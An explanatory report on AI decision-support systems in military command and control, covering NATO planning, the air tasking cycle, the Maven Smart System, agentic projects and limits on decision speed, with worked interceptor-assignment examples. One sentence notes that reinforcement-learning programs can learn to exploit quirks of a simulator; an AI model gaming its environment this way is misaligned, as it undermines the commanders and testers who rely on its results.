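# Artificial Intelligence in Military Command and Control: Real-Time Decision Support, Theatre-Wide Operations and the Problem of Testing

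## What command and control is and what AI does in it

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment this requires. A commander works through a staff of officers who collect reports, develop plans, write orders and track the results. Computers have done parts of this work since the 1950s. Armed forces are now adding AI decision-support systems, software that gathers data, describes the situation, proposes options and helps carry out what a human decides. Some of these systems serve a single artillery headquarters, while others serve the headquarters that runs a war across a whole region, where each decision commits more forces and it takes longer to learn whether the decision was right.

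### Command, control and their levels

Command sets the purpose of an operation and the conditions in which it begins. Control adjusts those conditions as events unfold. For example, a general exercises command by telling a division to hold a river line for a week, and the staff exercises control when it moves a reserve battalion because the enemy has crossed further north. *Command and Control*, a 1996 U.S. Marine Corps manual that is still current, describes control as feedback, the flow of information that shows a commander how far the situation has drifted from the goal. Some control, such as steering a missile in flight, happens so fast that only a computer can do it. According to the manual, devising tactics and strategy takes experienced people. Most staff work falls somewhere between these two kinds of task.

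Whether a machine can command depends partly on how command is defined. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) use the standard American definition, which they like because it leaves open who or what performs each function. They can therefore describe a machine taking over a task without first deciding whether doctrine permits it. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, contrasts the official wording with a 1999 definition by the researchers Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau. For McCann and Pigeau, command is the "creative expression of human will" that a mission requires, while control consists of the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Software can never command under this definition, but only because the definition reserves command for humans, which does not help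 a commander judge how much of a plan the software wrote.

Armed forces also sort decisions by level. At the tactical level, units fight battles and engagements. At the operational level, a headquarters plans campaigns and divides forces among them so that the battles together serve a government's aims. The strategic level concerns national or alliance aims and the resources for them. In NATO, the alliance's political council directs its strategic headquarters, SHAPE, which gives tasks to a joint force command. That command directs the land, air and maritime headquarters below it. A theatre is the whole region in which a war or campaign takes place, usually under one senior headquarters. The American equivalent of that headquarters is the combatant command, which is responsible for all US forces in a region or function. A tactical staff might consider which battery should fire at a vehicle,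 while a theatre staff considers which of several fronts gets the tanker aircraft that week. The damage from a bad theatre-level choice may appear days later and hundreds of kilometres away.

### How a staff makes a plan

Suppose that SHAPE orders a joint force command to reopen a blocked sea route and secure the port at its end. The command would plan the operation using the seven steps in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* has a nearly identical sequence for American planners.

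The staff first works out how much time it has. When headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the time available, so that those below can make their own plans. The staff sends out a warning order early, and a small team travels to the theatre to look at the ground and meet local authorities. In mission analysis, the staff then establishes what the mission involves, what the force must and must not do, and which assumptions the plan will rest on. It also works back from the objective to the "decisive conditions" that would achieve it, which here might be a cleared minefield and coastal missiles put out of action.

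Small teams then draft candidate plans, called courses of action. One might clear the mines first under air cover, another might land troops to take the missile batteries, and a third might bring the supplies in through a different port. NATO encourages originality here because it wants the least predictable plan that is still feasible. Every draft must pass five tests. It must be possible with the time, space and resources available; its likely gains must justify the losses and expense; it must be complete and consistent with doctrine; it must differ enough from the other drafts to give the commander a choice; and it must accomplish the mission. The staff reworks or drops any draft that fails. The commander sees the remaining drafts early and may remove some or add others.

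The whole staff then examines each plan, working out which forces each action needs and placing the different forces' actions on a shared timeline. It may also wargame the plans. People play each one against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, in turns of action, reaction and counter-action, and a referee rules on the results. NATO cautions that a wargame can only point to risks and opportunities, not validate or invalidate a plan. Wargaming also takes people and time, so a hurried staff may skip it, which is one reason fast simulation appeals to planners.

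The staff then compares the plans, using the same criteria and weights for each. The commander chooses the method of comparison, which may be a written argument, a rating of good, medium or bad, a numerical score, or a ranking. The commander may accept a plan, modify it, merge two, or tell the staff to develop a new one, and should explain the reasons for the decision, including the risks accepted. The staff writes the full plan only after this decision, while subordinate headquarters start on theirs.

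Planning continues after the orders go out, with staffs tying later decisions to conditions they can watch for. In NATO's worked example, if the threat of ground attack has degraded the main supply base for more than two weeks, and an alternate base is ready and guarded, the staff recommends moving there. Software could monitor conditions like these.

### Two cycles: the OODA loop and the air tasking cycle

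The best-known description of command as a repeating process comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who divided it into observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the 1996 manual, explains each step. Observing means taking in information about one's own forces, the surroundings and the enemy. Orienting means using estimates, assumptions and judgements to turn that information into a coherent mental picture. The decision may be an immediate reaction or a deliberate plan. Acting includes passing the decision on, supervising its execution and monitoring the results, which begin the loop again. Boyd held that whoever completes the loop faster gains an advantage, because the opponent is responding to a situation that has already changed.

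The loop suits a fighter pilot better than a theatre headquarters. As Richard and colleagues point out, it follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who may authorise what, how headquarters at different levels deal with one another, and who holds which information. NATO's cycle of collecting, deciding and effecting, arranged around a connecting function, shows more precisely where each task falls but omits the same things. A theatre contains many loops running at different speeds, and a slow one can delay the others.

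The air tasking cycle is a slow one. By this process a theatre's air staff plans, assigns and oversees each day's missions, and it conventionally needs 72 hours of preparation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, break it into these stages:

| Stage | Hours before flying begins | What the staff does |
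|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turns the senior commander's guidance into direction for the air forces |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Proposes targets and ranks them |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Matches targets to weapons, aircraft and crews |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Adds refuelling, callsigns, radio frequencies and airspace rules |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Directs the missions and adapts to events |
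| Assessment | During and after | Judges the results, which feed the next target list |

Each order covers one day and takes three days to prepare, so the staff is working on about three orders while crews fly a fourth. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute its survival to the complexity of the planning and the limits of the tools. Staff still compile much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies held at different commands become inconsistent. A quicker procedure handles unexpected targets, but it relies on a handful of aircraft kept on alert, so it cannot accommodate a commander who wants to move several dozen planned targets forward to the next day. One of the two authors saw this limit repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

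### Four functions that a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a way to describe how far a process like this is automated. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a single figure for how automated a system is would be misleading.

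Ammunition supply for US Army artillery shows how unevenly the four functions can develop. Units now send in stock reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, planners reconcile them by voice, email and chat, and someone draws up the order by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would combine stock levels with firing plans and keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. This would automate the first two functions and much of the third, and leave a person to release the order. If the army automated only the planning and still typed in the stock figures, its plans could rely on ammunition that units do not have.

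In the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software used across the US combatant commands, a human approves an artillery mission and the software then sends the target data and fire orders to the guns. Patriot air-defence batteries can perform all four functions without human intervention once operators have switched on automatic mode.

An error in one function of command and control carries into the next. In a fictional battle at the front of the U.S. Marine Corps manual, a general sees what looks like a fleet of enemy helicopters flying the same route for six hours. An intelligence sergeant, who has checked, explains that the sensors have picked up a row of power lines blowing in the wind. If the next function had also been automatic, the system would have begun responding to the power lines as if they were an attack.

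### Who approves, and when support becomes decision

A person can hold authority over a machine's action in several ways. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval of each action. With a human "on the loop", it goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. If the officer is distracted, asleep or cut off, the action is stopped in the first case but goes ahead in the second. A person can also set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a class of target, and the machine acts within them without further approval. How well these limits work depends on how well the person who set them foresaw the situation.

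Nearly all decision-support systems formally fall under the approval rule, but that does not settle who decides. In NATO's procedure, the commander sets the selection criteria, sees the drafts early and can demand a new one. If software drafts, tests and ranks the plans, a commander who takes the top one keeps full legal authority, but the software has mostly determined the choice. Richard and colleagues place this shift in control even earlier, when an AI system selects which sources to consult. The system then determines what information reaches the commander and so acquires a share of the decision rights, often without anyone having decided to grant it.

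Human staffs also filter information, since no general reads every report. But a general can ask an intelligence officer what a summary omits and why, and will know whose judgement it was. An officer with ten seconds for each of several hundred recommendations gives the same formal approval as an officer with an hour for one, but can examine much less. An organisation chart therefore cannot show whether a system supports decisions or makes them, because that depends on whether the person approving its recommendations can see the alternatives and has time to examine them.

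### What the different techniques contribute

"AI" covers several techniques that do different jobs in command and control. Image recognition is trained on labelled pictures to find and classify objects, such as vehicles in satellite photographs or drone video. It belongs to the first two functions because it outputs a label and a confidence score, not a recommended action. It tends to fail on objects that look different from those in its training pictures.

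Optimisation searches for the best arrangement of limited resources, and it is much older than the current wave of AI. In the allocation stage of the air tasking cycle, it can be used to assign aircraft to targets. Let x(i,j) equal 1 if aircraft i attacks target j and 0 if it does not, and let v(i,j) be the value of that pairing. The program searches for the assignment with the largest total of v(i,j) × x(i,j), subject to limits on fuel, weapons and the number of missions each aircraft can fly. Tankers, escorts and timing add many more variables. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the problem to scheduling parcel deliveries at FedEx, UPS and Amazon, and consider it ideal for software. The result is best only for the values entered, which express the commander's priorities as numbers.

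In reinforcement learning, a program improves through trial and error, usually in a simulation, by adjusting its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. It can find tactics that nobody wrote down, or play the opponent in a wargame for as long as needed. It can also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist on a real battlefield.

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read reports and draft documents. This is useful in headquarters, where much of the information is in slides, messages and free text. Van Rijn and colleagues expect the models to combine text, images and sensor data and to suggest creative courses of action. A well-written plan may still route a convoy over a bridge that cannot carry it, so developers have good reason to pair language models with tools that calculate.

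An agentic system puts such a model in a control loop with memory and tools. It pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources, tools and subtasks. Richard and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a planning system receives a campaign objective and delegates supply, strike options and intelligence collection to subordinate agents. It merges their answers into courses of action and revises these unprompted as the situation changes. Agentic systems are useful because they make such choices themselves, but this also makes them hard to test.

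### Before 2020

The US military began automating parts of command and control before most current AI techniques existed. SAGE, the US air-defence network that entered service in 1958, fed radar reports into computers that tracked aircraft and calculated courses for interceptors, while operators at screens made the decisions. In the 1980s the US military deployed Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system, both with rule-based software that could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically. DART, a logistics planner funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, helped schedule the movement of forces to the Gulf in 1991. DARPA's Deep Green programme of 2008 was more ambitious. A commander would sketch options on a map, and software would simulate where each might lead and indicate which future was becoming likely, so that the staff could plan ahead. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started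 in 2017, had the narrower purpose of detecting objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. In August 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held its first experiment with the Maven Smart System, which by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's account did not go especially well. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences for the software.

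## How the systems are built, according to official and technical documents

Public information about the design of AI command systems comes from press releases, contract announcements, vendors' demonstrations and a few studies by researchers with access to the users. These sources describe what a system should do much more often than how well it does it, but their descriptions of the parts largely match. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions: the software takes in data, generates information for each user, lets users build their own displays and procedures, automates the steps that follow a decision, shares its contents with other headquarters, and connects to older military systems. An air-defence staff deciding which battery should fire at which incoming missile would depend on all six.

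### From incoming data to a common map

The staff's software takes in data in different formats, including radar tracks, satellite warnings, stock reports from the batteries, weather data, chat messages and written orders. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. The software also has to identify when several reports describe the same object. Two radars and a satellite may report one missile at slightly different positions and times, and software that treated each report as a separate missile would show three.

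Developers deal with this through a shared data model, a common set of definitions for the things a staff tracks. Each missile, battery, bridge or unit has one record, which contains properties such as its position and links to related records. A battery's record, for example, links to its brigade and the interceptors it holds. The software has to work out which record each new report belongs to. If it merges reports of two different missiles, one of them disappears from the picture, and if it treats two reports of the same missile as separate, a battery may waste an interceptor on a missile that does not exist. Officers may not notice either mistake, because they see the finished record and not the reports behind it.

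Generating information starts with detection. In Maven, image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst then confirms or rejects. The volume of imagery makes a filter unavoidable. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its pictures. But an analyst who reviews these boxes will catch a false detection much more easily than a launcher the model missed.

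The software then tailors its output to the user. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, an air defender gets a list of threatening objects and the units able to intercept them, a supply planner gets the units most likely to run short, and a combatant commander gets unusual patterns in the adversary's behaviour and suggested responses. A radar operator can recheck a track, but the commander's output is the hardest to check because whether behaviour is unusual depends on the software's definition of normal.

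All this appears on a common map that several headquarters can see at once. Users can arrange their own displays and redesign procedures, for instance by running two steps in parallel, but this also lets them drop a check from a procedure. Several three- and four-star headquarters already brief from the live Maven display instead of slides. This spares staff from reconciling conflicting copies, but an error in one record reaches every headquarters at the same time.

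### Matching interceptors to missiles

Once it has the operational picture, the software can suggest which unit should do what. CSIS describes an algorithm in Maven that proposes and ranks candidate units for a strike. The textbook form of this problem, weapon-target assignment, can be solved by hand when there are few weapons and targets.

In an example with invented figures, two batteries, North and South, each have one interceptor ready. Three missiles are approaching a port, an airfield and a fuel depot. The commander has given each place a value, and the software has an estimate of each battery's chance of hitting each missile.

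| Missile heading for | Value of the place | North's chance of a hit | South's chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Airfield | 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fuel depot | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Let v(j) be the value of the place that missile j threatens, and p(i,j) the chance that battery i hits that missile. Let x(i,j) equal 1 if battery i fires at missile j and 0 if it does not. The software searches for the assignment with the largest value of

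S = Σⱼ v(j) × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − p(i,j) × x(i,j))]

where each battery fires at most once. The product is the chance that every interceptor sent at missile j misses, so the bracket is the chance that at least one hits. S is then the value that the defence can expect to save, assuming that the shots succeed or fail independently and that any missile that gets through destroys its target.

The best assignment sends South against the port missile and North against the airfield missile, which saves an expected 10 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.7 = 12.6. South protects the port slightly less well than North would, but it is nearly useless at the airfield, so North does more good there. An officer in a hurry might instead start with the most valuable place and the battery best able to protect it. North would then fire at the port missile, for 10 × 0.8 = 8, and South would do best against the depot missile, for 4 × 0.6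 = 2.4, giving a total of 10.4. Firing both interceptors at the port missile would raise the port's chance of survival to 0.94 but save only 9.4 in all. The officer who approves the best plan should know that it leaves the depot undefended.

Now suppose South's radar has developed a fault that cuts its chance of stopping the port missile to 0.3, but the crew's report has not reached the software. The software recommends the same assignment and still displays 12.6, but the true figure is 10 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.7 = 8.6. With the correct input, it would have assigned North to the port and South to the depot, for a total of 10.4, and the port would have had an 80 percent chance of survival instead of 30 percent.

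A smaller error would not have changed the best plan, because the recommendation stays correct as long as South's chance of stopping the port missile is above 0.48. If the software displayed this threshold, an officer would know which figure to confirm by radio before approving the plan. An error in the value assigned to a site can also make the recommendation wrong, and sensors cannot correct it. If the depot should be valued at 8 instead of 4 because it holds the last aviation fuel in the theatre, the best plan is again North for the port and South for the depot, with an expected value of 12.8.

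Real cases are much larger. Twenty batteries firing once each at any of 50 missiles have about 10³⁴ possible assignments, so a program has to find a good answer without trying them all. It would also have to consider saving interceptors for a second wave, which the example leaves out.

### Approval and the order

People can intervene at several points. An analyst confirms a detection, an officer checks that the target is lawful and ranks it, and a commander approves the pairing of target and weapon. Probasco (2024) studied Maven's development with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition*. There, the software sent each strike request up the chain of command for approval. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in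 the same interface.

The steps after approval are automated. Maven sends artillery orders through AFATDS, the older system that the US Army and Marine Corps use to direct their guns. A higher headquarters is more likely to send a situation report or a fragmentary order, which amends an order already in force. The systems exchange the data directly, so nobody has to retype it. This saves time and avoids copying mistakes, but it also removes a clerk who might have noticed that a coordinate was in a friendly town.

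Information sharing matters most in a theatre headquarters, which works with allies and with people of different clearances. Maven restricts what users see according to their role and clearance, so two officers looking at the common map may see different things. A separate tool helps staff decide what they may release to partner countries. It uses a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search.

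### The Maven Smart System and its spread

Project Maven still produces image-recognition models, and staffs use them with much other data in software called the Maven Smart System. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests. Palantir, a data-integration company, later became the main industry partner.

The version that Probasco studied grew out of a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, on a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave two of them the same task to see whose approach worked better. When soldiers noticed that a model performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched off a model whose accuracy had dropped. Engineers sat beside the users during these exercises, which is difficult to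 keep up once a system has tens of thousands of users.

Palantir later added language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, where users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, build assistants with access to their command's data, and create new functions without writing code. In principle, the model can be replaced. The first was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon required its contractors to remove in 2026 because of a dispute over terms of use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that bringing in other models had not been easy because each takes a lot of work to integrate into classified networks.

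Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had increased demand, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). From 1 October the Marine Corps told its organisations at every level to give authorised personnel accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), which puts the contract ceiling at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard is pursuing the system too. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The user figures show how fast the Pentagon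 has expanded access, but not how often account holders use Maven or whether they direct strikes with it.

Maven's uses are also spreading. In *Cameron Stanley*, Edwards (2026) reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, listed logistics, supply chains, readiness, budgeting, the positioning of forces and simulation. But in the same month the Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley runs, still described Maven in its list of projects as a tactical platform for detecting objects in sensor data. Stanley said in March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine" older systems, while *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him as saying "six, eight, ten".

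Official sources became less informative in the autumn. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office and removed all but two leadership posts from its website. Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. The independent accounts have gaps too. Probasco left out details of the system because it was in operational use, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents. These sources can establish that a function exists or is planned, but not how often the detections are wrong, how long officers spend on each approval or how many recommendations they refuse. A commander would need those figures to decide how far to trust the software.

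### Agent Network and Thunderforge

An analyst using Maven typically brings a task to the software. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are supposed to look for developments continuously and present options to commanders "within seconds". The agents scan both intelligence and operational systems, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. Palantir provides the foundation, and Lumbra, a newer company, provides the software that coordinates the agents' work. Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy.

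The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The CDAO describes the scope of Agent Network as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An agent that reduces thousands of reports to four options has already made a selection, so the two statements are compatible only if "select" means making the final choice.

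In *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Washington Technology that people across the department are building their own agents and that monitoring how each one performs is a major challenge. In the same article, Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, objects that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question, so he expects errors on tasks above a certain complexity. An agent can get around much of this by working in many steps or by passing the calculation to a conventional program, such as the interceptor optimiser above, though someone then has to check that it passed on the right problem.

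Thunderforge concentrates on planning and simulation. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs the project at the Pacific and European commands with the company Scale AI. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that traditionally takes specialists weeks of coding. Much of the public detail is advertising. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which has a trial result in its title, is a sponsored page for an e-book. Any time saved also depends on how long people need to check what the agents built. If an agent enters the wrong range for an enemy missile, every run of the simulation will contain the same error, so repeated runs will not reveal it.

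### The Army's common data layer

Maven grew from targeting towards general command, whereas the US Army designed Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) from the start to replace many separate systems, with applications for different staff functions on top of a common data layer. With a common layer, ten programs need only ten connections, instead of the 45 they would need to exchange data directly with one another. The Army can also add new sensors and AI models without changing every existing program.

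Two teams of companies spent nearly a year developing rival versions with two Army divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the data layer, and in October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). Anduril's Lattice platform is now the layer that all other companies' products have to connect to, although Anduril argues, reasonably, that no single company should control all of the Army's command software.

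The first expansion is to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific that may be thousands of miles apart, with unreliable communications. This makes a shared picture hard to maintain, since a unit that loses its link has only an old copy. Computing power is also scarce near the front. In Heininger (2025), *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects for command and control, says that strategic headquarters have almost unlimited storage and computing, but in the foxhole "it's an entirely different story". The Army therefore wants soldiers and developers to be able to adjust models in the field. Units could then hold different versions of the same model, and a test of one version would not show how another behaves. As in Maven, models nominate targets from sensor data, and a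 commander decides whether to order fire.

The Pentagon also plans a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 and that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but the memo's signatories say that Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. The reported milestones concern authorities, career fields and the choice of a commander. For theatre operations, a larger question is how the new headquarters would share control of unmanned forces with the regional commands.

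### Why data is harder to obtain than software

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle, two processes that no AI decision-support system yet manages as a whole. They concluded that the main obstacle in both was access to data, since delivery companies already run scheduling software on a comparable scale. Those companies have a continuously updated record of their packages, vehicles, warehouses and workers, but the US military has no such record of its own forces.

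Resupplying artillery takes four steps. The first is to forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, based on the planned targets, which Maven already holds. The second is to find out what each unit has left. Units report their stocks and their expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, and an Army software project is trying to make these reports digital and more accurate. The third is to draw up the order, for which Maven would need information about depots, trucks and crews as detailed as what it now holds about the guns. The fourth is to move the ammunition, which requires a live map of usable and threatened routes. Army engineers are developing tools for such a map. With all this in place, software could produce a delivery plan in minutes and revise it when a bridge closes.

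One missing fact can delay a plan. In an example from the same study, a target requires four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may use. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. The squadron's records show whether those pilots are qualified, but if the software can't access those records, someone has to ask the squadron.

Units tend to treat such records as local administration, and the people who keep them worry that others will misread the figures or find mistakes. The Pentagon has been calling for better data sharing for twenty years. Intelligence and unit positions now circulate fairly well, but data on stocks, trucks and qualifications mostly does not. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect strong support from senior leaders to overcome the resistance this time. The Pentagon's earlier calls are a reason for caution,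 as is their survey of Air Force planning software, which identified seven tools, only one of which appeared to run on live data in the air operations centres.

Stanley said that the war with Iran had exposed the need for a clearer view of the department's munitions stocks, which supports their finding. Computing power is another constraint, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges.

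The argument is strongest for facts about one's own side, which exist somewhere and need only reach the software. Even with perfect records of its own trucks and pilots, a headquarters would still have to estimate some of the inputs that decide the plan, such as the chance of intercepting a new type of missile or which road the enemy will attack along tomorrow.

### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's communications agency and Palantir completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO, a version of the American product, on 25 March 2025 and planned to have it in use within 30 days, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. Its users are in Allied Command Operations, which SHAPE heads. NATO could move so quickly because the software already existed. However, NATO's data belong to many governments, each with its own rules on release, so the sharing function has to handle more rules than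 it would in a purely American headquarters.

In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the British government promised a Digital Targeting Web by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. For example, a ship's radar might find a target that an aircraft or drone then attacks. In September 2025 the government also announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for decision-making and targeting, and identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. That figure covers possible rather than confirmed orders, so it does not show how much of the network will run on Palantir's software.

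The evidence for China is more indirect. The Chinese military publishes some of its requests for proposals, and a February 2026 Georgetown study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, used them to work out what the military wants from AI in command and targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the study as evidence of China's experiments with tactical and strategic decision support. The requests show what units hope to buy, but they do not establish that a company delivered a system or that it worked. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public.

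Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin (2026), in *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, call Maven a permanent part of the American joint command system and list its weaknesses. They say recognition becomes less accurate under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage and decoys. They also say that storing classified data centrally creates a security risk, that the volume of output can overload a commander, and that allies' data laws make data sharing fragile. Zhang and Li say operations in Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran confirmed Maven's value, but they tie none of the weaknesses to a particular test or operation. Their list is therefore weak evidence of how Maven performs, though better evidence of where Chinese officers see opportunities. An opponent who expects detection models to fail against decoys has good reason to deploy more decoys.

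## What theory predicts about faster decisions across a theatre

Armed forces buy these systems largely for speed. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) said that "speed wins" in adopting AI and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether rapid adoption is worthwhile depends partly on the older claim that the side which decides faster wins.

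### Why a faster side might win

In briefing charts reproduced by the website Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd advises commanders to work at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, to get inside its decision cycle, so that the enemy finds them unpredictable and becomes confused. Suppose an enemy needs three days to move its air defences to whichever area is under attack. An attacker who changes areas every four days faces those defences on the last day, but one who changes every two days has always moved on before they arrive. Changing every day would gain little more against this enemy, so extra speed loses most of its value once the attacker is faster than the enemy's response.

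HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, traces Boyd's idea to air combat. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, complains that people often reduce it to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. A fighter pilot sees within seconds whether a turn has worked, but a theatre staff may wait days for damage reports, and any orders it issues in the meantime rest on the same old information. War Room (2026), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, warns that the push for speed is turning Boyd's loop into a one-way "vector" from prediction to action that no longer corrects itself. A side may also do better to act when its advantage is greatest than to act as early as possible, according to *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power.

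*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that a side with AI can filter information, rank options and commit its forces early, which leaves the opponent with few good responses and gives politicians less time to intervene. Annett treats this as an advantage to exploit, but cites no campaign or measurement to support the claim.

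### The bottleneck calculation

Speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole by a smaller factor. Let p be the share of the total time that the software affects, and s the factor by which it accelerates that share. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. In a simplified air tasking cycle, 48 of the 72 hours are staff work that software can speed up. The senior commander's guidance at the start and the squadrons' preparations at the end take the other 24.

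| Change to the cycle | Accelerated work (hours) | Everything else (hours) | Whole cycle (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 24 | 72 | 1 |
| Staff work 5 times faster | 9.6 | 24 | 33.6 | 2.1 |
| Staff work 10 times faster | 4.8 | 24 | 28.8 | 2.5 |
| Staff work 10 times faster, with 6 hours of added checks | 4.8 | 30 | 34.8 | 2.1 |
| Staff work takes no time | 0 | 24 | 24 | 3 |

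After a tenfold speedup, the staff work takes only 4.8 hours, so even perfect software could save at most another 4.8 hours. Cutting the other 24 hours by a quarter would save six.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to speed up the stages for targets, weapons and orders, which now last 24, 30 and 6 hours. These add up to 60 of the 72 hours, but two of the stages overlap by 12 hours, so together they take 48. Allocating aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software could draft a schedule in minutes, and the job might take a few hours with review and revision. Producing the orders would take little longer than checking them. But the two researchers do not expect software to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably, only to collect information for the experienced people who do. A tenfold gain across all 48 hours is therefore optimistic. Their estimates also rest on comparisons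 with delivery companies and Army targeting.

The case for using AI to make air plans more flexible is stronger than the case for using it to shorten the planning cycle. The staff locks the target list 36 hours before flying begins. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the tankers, escorts and timings of several more. People can rarely work through all these changes in time, but software could calculate them and offer a few workable plans. This would help a commander even if the planning cycle still took 72 hours. A staff could also use the time it saves to compare more plans instead of acting sooner.

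Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides and who checks. If a general approves targets at one meeting each morning, finishing the target list at noon instead of midnight doesn't get it approved any sooner.

Aircraft, weapons and transport also limit how many targets a force can attack. In a hypothetical theatre, crews can attack 250 targets a day, ships and trucks deliver enough weapons each day for 180, and the depots hold enough for another 1,400. If the staff can plan only 200 attacks a day, the force draws weapons for 20 targets from the depots daily, and the reserve lasts 70 days. If software lets the staff plan 1,000 a day, the force attacks 250 and the reserve runs out after 20 days. From then on it can attack only 180 a day, however fast the staff plans, though better planning may still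 direct those attacks at more important targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the same problem in the artillery, where faster targeting will soon leave the guns without ammunition unless resupply also speeds up.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

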